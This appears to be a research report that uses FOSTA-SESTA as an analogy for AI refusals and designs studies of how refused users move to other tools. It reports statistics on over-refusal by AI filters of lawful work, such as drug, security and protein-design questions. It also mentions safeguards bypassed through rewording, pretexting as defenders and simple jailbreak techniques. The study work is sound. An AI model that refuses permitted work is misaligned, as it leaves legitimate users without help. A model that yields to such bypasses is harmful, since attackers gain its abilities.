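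The bill appears to have been last reintroduced on 17 December 2024. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2024) announced the reintroduction along with a letter urging federal agencies to conduct a national study. Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, and that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, so supporters would have to introduce the bill again. The agencies could begin a study without it.

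The bill would give the Department of Health and Human Services a year to report on sex workers' safety, health, housing, income and contact with the police, including differences between marginalised groups. The Justice Department would have the same year to report on trafficking investigations. A summary from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office says the health study would include interviews with organisations that serve sex workers and surveys conducted by those organisations. Working through these organisations would reach people whom officials could not, but it would repeat the selection problem unless Health and Human Services also recruited participants in other ways.

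The bill's sponsors also expected a particular result. Khanna told Reason in 2019 that the data would "convince people that FOSTA/SESTA was an overreach". An independent team could reduce the risk of bias by publishing its questions and planned comparisons before collecting any answers. It would still lack a proper baseline, because participants would have to remember how they worked more than eight years ago. This would be less of a problem for the Justice Department's half of the study, because investigators' case files from before April 2018 should still exist.

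## What FOSTA-SESTA can and cannot show about AI refusals

FOSTA-SESTA and AI usage policies can burden people in similar ways. A company facing a legal or reputational risk restricts more than it has to, and people lose a tool they used for lawful work. They then look for another, and those who can't switch safely are harmed the most.

| Step | Commercial sex websites | AI models |
|---|---|---|
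| Risk to the company | Prosecution and lawsuits for facilitating prostitution | Lawsuits over harmful advice, government action, bad publicity |
| Broad restriction | Craigslist removed its whole personals section | Filters block some requests that are probably harmless |
| Lost tool | Advertisements, references, lists of dangerous clients | An explanation, a draft or an analysis |
| Movement elsewhere | Mostly to offshore sites | Rewording, other models, forums; rates unknown |
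| People who can't move safely | Those who couldn't afford paid listings | Probably those without money, hardware or proof of their job |

The evidence that legal risk drove the restrictions on websites is uneven. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which sued to overturn the law, cites Majic and colleagues' survey as showing that fear of liability led platforms to ban sex workers en masse. But the respondents were sex workers, who can't see how companies make decisions, and the foundation helped to fund the survey. Craigslist, which closed its personals section voluntarily, is a better example of a website responding to legal risk than Backpage, which the government seized.

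The clearest AI example is the stricter filter Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the US government restricted the model's export. Nobody has measured what users did after the filter interrupted them.

### Where the comparison fails

Backpage was useful to advertisers because clients went there. When it closed, both groups had to find a new site, and a site without clients was of little use to advertisers. Sex workers also lost places to talk to each other. Davisson and Alati write in *Difficult to Just Exist* (2024) that many social media sites shut down forums used by sex workers after the law passed.

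A refusal withholds help from one person, who can switch to another model even if nobody else does. But when a service is built on someone else's model, a change to that model can affect all of the service's users at once. For example, if a needle exchange runs its chatbot on a model that becomes stricter about drugs, everyone who uses the chatbot loses the same answers.

The market for sex advertising took about six months to recover, but moving to another chatbot may take minutes, so the rate at which advertisements reappeared can't be used to estimate how many refused requests reappear on other models. A model may also refuse a question and then answer it a minute later, unlike a website, which is either open or closed.

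The two kinds of movement also differ in how visible they are to researchers. Anyone can count public advertisements without asking permission, but private chats leave no public trace. If a security analyst stops using Claude and installs another model on a laptop, Anthropic sees only that the analyst stopped.

FOSTA-SESTA is more useful as a guide to what to measure. Advertisement numbers recovered while many sex workers still reported lower incomes and fewer safety tools. A count of AI requests could mislead in the same way, because people may ask as many questions as before but get worse answers.

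### Rewording the request

Rewording a request is often the easiest response to a refusal, and small changes can greatly affect whether it is refused again. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on choices between certain outcomes and gambles. In one task, the model's safety filter refused 89% of requests that described the gamble first and 1% of those that described the certain outcome first.

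Few users would think of swapping the two options, and the filter gave no reason for its refusals. Repeated attempts can also look suspicious, because an outreach worker who asks about heroin in five different ways behaves much like someone trying to get around the safeguards, which usage policies forbid.

### Another company's model

How much a user gains by switching models depends on how differently the models treat the same request. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin et al., 2025) compared models on 166 prompts from 32 categories that leading models typically refuse. A higher score meant fewer refusals, except in three categories where a refusal earned credit.

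| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.8 |

These models are now old, and the company that made Hermes 4 also wrote the test. The scores don't measure false refusals, because some of the prompts may warrant a refusal. One of the three exceptions was human trafficking, so refusing a sex worker's request that merely resembled trafficking could raise a model's score. The test still shows that switching could matter, because Hermes 4 is a further-trained version of Llama 3.1 and the extra training more than doubled its score.

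In a newer comparison, *RefusalBench* (unrelated to the Hermes 4 test of the same name), Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put 141 questions about protein design to 19 models in May 2026 and found even larger differences, with refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Refusals could be predicted from the company that made the model, but not from the company's country. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, and nearly all of those refusals came with the same safety-policy explanation. The researchers think the cause lies in Anthropic's service rather than in the individual models. If so, switching from one Claude model to another may not help a biologist much.

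None of the three groups in this report usually asks about protein design. Weidener and colleagues also cite an older test on controlled substances, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of questions and a Mistral model tried to answer all of them. Those questions are closer to what an outreach worker would ask, but the refusal rates don't show whether Mistral's answers were right.

AI models rarely refuse questions on ordinary subjects. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions in nine languages to four models and found open refusals in 0.44% of GPT-4o's answers, 0.06% of GPT-5.4's and none of Gemini 3 Flash's. A nurse with routine questions would rarely need to switch models because of a refusal, so nurses could serve as a comparison group for outreach workers.

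Switching may still be hard for people who have built their work around one model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified the reasons people gave for wanting to keep GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it, and the lack of an equivalent alternative made up 17.3% of them. The posts came from a campaign to save the model, so they probably overstate how hard it is for most users to switch.

### Open-weight models, forums and giving up

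Open-weight models appeal to people who want fewer restrictions, but not all of them are permissive. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b was the strictest model in the Hermes comparison. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Members liked the privacy and the absence of filters they saw as paternalistic, but complained that open models were generally less capable.

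Some security firms divide their work between commercial and local models. According to Antipov, Crowdfense still uses commercial models to reverse-engineer software, but uses local models to find flaws and write exploits. A study that recorded only whether a firm had cancelled its subscription would miss this partial move to local models.

Other people turn to forums. Wang (2026), in *AI applications in supporting online vulnerable communities*, writes that stigma and criminalisation push people who use drugs away from formal care and towards online communities. Volunteers in these forums may know more than a chatbot, but they aren't always online, and Wang warns that delays can be fatal. One advantage of a forum over a private chat is that other people can read and correct the answer.

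Some people stop looking for help after a refusal. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that a sudden refusal can leave a distressed person isolated and without support, but its argument is theoretical and it doesn't measure how often this happens. Kireyev cites earlier research in which about 45% of long-term abandonments of a chatbot followed a single failure to make progress. That doesn't prove the failure caused the user to leave, and Kireyev's own study followed users only within a conversation.

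The best direct evidence of switching is still Hugging Face's move to GLM-5.2 after commercial models refused to analyse a break-in at the company. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. A refused user may therefore leave and later return with better access, but a short study would record the departure as permanent. No published study appears to have followed a group of refused users from one tool to another.

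### Choosing a date and a comparison group

To study displacement, researchers need to know the date a model became stricter and have records of what people did before and after it. Participants would agree to install software that counts the tasks they do with each AI tool. Researchers would compare people whose work was heavily exposed to the new restriction with people whose work was less exposed, much as economists compared cities that had relied on Backpage to different degrees.

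Researchers should measure exposure before the change, for example as the share of each person's tasks in the previous eight weeks that involved malware, drugs or commercial sex. If they measured it afterwards, an analyst who had given up asking about malware would look unexposed.

Fable 5's history includes two dates that a study could use. One is 12 June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew the model. A script run by the programmer Willison (2026) showed access ending at 6:59 p.m. Pacific time. Users had only hours to prepare, which helps a study because few could have switched in advance. But accountants lost the model along with security analysts, so studying the withdrawal can show how people replace a missing model, not whether a restriction affects some groups more than others.

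Fable 5's return on 1 July with a stricter filter is a better test of uneven burden. Security workers and programmers would be the obvious groups to treat as exposed. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that dozens of prominent security leaders feared the government's action would weaken American cyber defences. Their concern is a reason to study defenders, but it doesn't show how many changed tools.

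Timing would still complicate the comparison. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 less than two weeks after releasing it, so there is hardly any earlier use to compare with. GLM-5.2 also came out in June, at a lower price than its American rivals, and some security workers would have tried it even if Fable 5 had never changed.

Researchers could separate the filter's effect from the new rival's by comparing tasks done by the same person. If analysts switched to GLM-5.2 because it was cheap, they would probably use it for emails as well as malware work. If they switched only for malware work, the filter is the more likely cause. To get a longer baseline, researchers would have to recruit a panel before the next change and keep it running. They wouldn't have to wait long, because new models appear often.

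### A worked example

These invented figures show the average number of tasks per person each week.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed group, original model | 50 | 35 | −15 |
| Comparison group, original model | 50 | 47 | −3 |
| Exposed group, other tools | 10 | 23 | +13 |
| Comparison group, other tools | 10 | 14 | +4 |

Use of the original model fell by 15 tasks in the exposed group, but it would probably have fallen by three without the restriction, so the estimated effect of the restriction is a loss of 12 tasks. Use of other tools rose by 13 tasks in the exposed group and by four in the comparison group, so the restriction moved nine of the 12 lost tasks to other tools.

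displacement = tasks that reappeared ÷ tasks lost = 9 ÷ 12 = 75%

Without the comparison group, the calculation would be 13 ÷ 15, or 87%. The remaining three tasks a week may have gone undone, or people may have done them by hand or asked a colleague. Software can't distinguish these possibilities, so participants would need to answer a short question about what happened to those tasks.

The unit should be a task and not a message, so that repeated attempts at one question don't count as extra work.

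Detecting the loss is much easier than measuring where the tasks went. If individual changes in use have a standard deviation of 20 tasks, a study with about 44 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 12 tasks. With 200 in each group, the estimated loss and gain would each have a standard error of 2 tasks. If those errors are independent, the 95% interval for displacement runs from about 34% to 116%, which is too wide to be very useful. Narrowing it to 20 percentage points on either side would take about 830 people in each group.

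A study of security workers might reach that number through employers, but a study of sex workers almost certainly wouldn't. It might do better to report the number of lost tasks and use interviews to describe where people went.

### Whether the new tool is worse

A displacement rate of 75% can overstate how much people recover, because it includes tasks that the new tool does badly. Suppose the old model got 5% of answers wrong and the new one gets 15% wrong. Each person's nine displaced tasks would then produce 1.35 wrong answers a week instead of 0.45. If the questions are about drug interactions, the extra wrong answers could do more harm than the loss of the other three tasks.

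Researchers can check accuracy without reading anyone's private requests by writing their own questions on the same subjects, sending them to the tools that participants moved to, and asking people from the occupation to grade the answers. The questions should include some that a model ought to refuse, because a more permissive tool may simply have weaker safeguards. In Weidener and colleagues' test, three of the 19 models failed to refuse even the prompts chosen as clear cases for refusal.

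Switching to another tool can slow a worker's tasks, and setting up the tool also takes time. If each displaced task takes ten minutes longer, the worker loses 90 minutes a week. Cisco Talos notes that buying the hardware to run a large model can take months. Talos suggests that companies install a gateway that detects refusals and automatically sends those requests to another model. The gateway's records would also provide a direct count of displaced requests, but only for employees of firms that can afford a gateway.

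Switching tools can improve privacy, as it did when Hugging Face moved to a local model, or make it worse. A sex worker who moves from a paid chatbot to an unfamiliar free app might be giving intimate details about clients to a company with weaker protections. The study should record whether the new tool stores conversations, who can read them and whether the user can delete them.

### Recruiting stigmatised workers safely

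Tracking people across several tools reveals more about them than tracking their use of one. For sex workers and people who use drugs, a leak could lead to arrest, eviction or losing custody of a child, so the study should collect as little data as possible.

The software should send only weekly totals for a few broad subjects, and participants should be able to inspect or delete these totals before it sends them. The researchers don't need names, employers, exact locations or the text of any request. They should merge categories that contain only a few people, because "male escort, rural Vermont" could identify someone even without a name attached. In the United States, they can seek a federal Certificate of Confidentiality, which protects identifiable research data from most court demands.

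Community organisations could introduce the study and help write its questions. Wang reached online drug communities through forum moderators and harm-reduction practitioners, who already had people's trust. But moderators can describe only what they see, and the people they know may differ from those who avoid forums. Researchers should therefore recruit through several organisations, and through clinics or advertisements unconnected with any campaign.

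Participants should be paid the same whether or not they report refusals, or they will have a reason to find some. Cash or gift cards would suit people without bank accounts. A partner organisation could hand these out in exchange for numbered codes, so that the researchers never learn who was paid and the organisation never sees the answers. Participants should be able to consent verbally, because signed forms would create the list of names that the rest of the design avoids.

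If software conducts the interviews, *Can AI interview?* (2026) recommends running open-weight models on researchers' own computers for work with sensitive populations, which keeps the data under the researchers' control. Researchers would need to test the model first, because one that refuses to discuss drugs or paid sex would cut off the answers the study most needs. In the paper's tests, the most transparent model, OLMo 7B, didn't interview well enough to use.

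### Counting the harm that refusals prevent

A study that measured only lost work would make every restriction look bad. Researchers also have to find out what happened to people who wanted to do harm, because those people can switch tools too. A refusal does little to stop attackers who can switch easily, or to burden legitimate workers who can do the same.

Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 legitimate tasks and 40 harmful ones in a month. Users take 750 of the legitimate tasks to another tool, where each takes ten minutes longer, adding 125 hours in total. The other 250 don't reappear. If 90% of the harmful tasks succeed elsewhere, the filter has stopped four, and if only 30% do, it has stopped 28. Stopping even four could justify the burden on legitimate users if they were ransomware attacks on hospitals, but probably not if they were attempts to deface a personal website.

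Researchers can't recruit attackers for a panel, but they can estimate how easily attackers could switch to another model. Professional testers could try the same harmful task on an isolated network, first with the restricted model and then with the best alternative that anyone can download. The difference in success and time would show how much the restriction hinders an attacker. Some testers should pose as defenders, because attackers in recent breaches tricked models that way, according to AsiaOne.

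The answer will change as the alternatives improve. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that this open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The paper was published by Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but a US government centre also assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

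Anthropic had announced a model with similar abilities, Claude Mythos Preview, about five months earlier and given it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Restricting access may therefore have given defenders a head start of several months, even though it couldn't keep the ability from attackers permanently. A study that began after GLM-5.3 came out would miss that benefit.

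The time defenders lose also matters more when attacks are increasing. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a run of critical software flaws in October 2026 as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. That strengthens both the case for keeping powerful models from attackers and the case for letting defenders use them. A count of newly disclosed flaws can't settle which case is stronger, because defenders find flaws in order to fix them.

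Prevented harm is harder to estimate for harm-reduction workers and sex workers than for security researchers. A tester can attack an isolated computer, but a trial that gives people dangerous drug advice would be unethical. People studying refusals could instead ask toxicologists to judge what a refused answer would have added to easily found information and how it might have changed the person's behavior. For sex work, people who have investigated or survived trafficking could judge which refused requests would have helped a trafficker control someone. They should also judge answered requests, because the policy's record includes harmful requests that got through.

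Displacement can also hide harm from those who might stop it, as it did when sex advertising moved offshore. An AI company can ban a user who plans an attack or, in some cases, alert the police, but it can't do either once that person runs a model on their own hardware. Cisco Talos says that state-backed hackers moved to locally run models after companies banned them, though it gives no figures. A fall in misuse on a company's service is therefore weak evidence that misuse has fallen overall.
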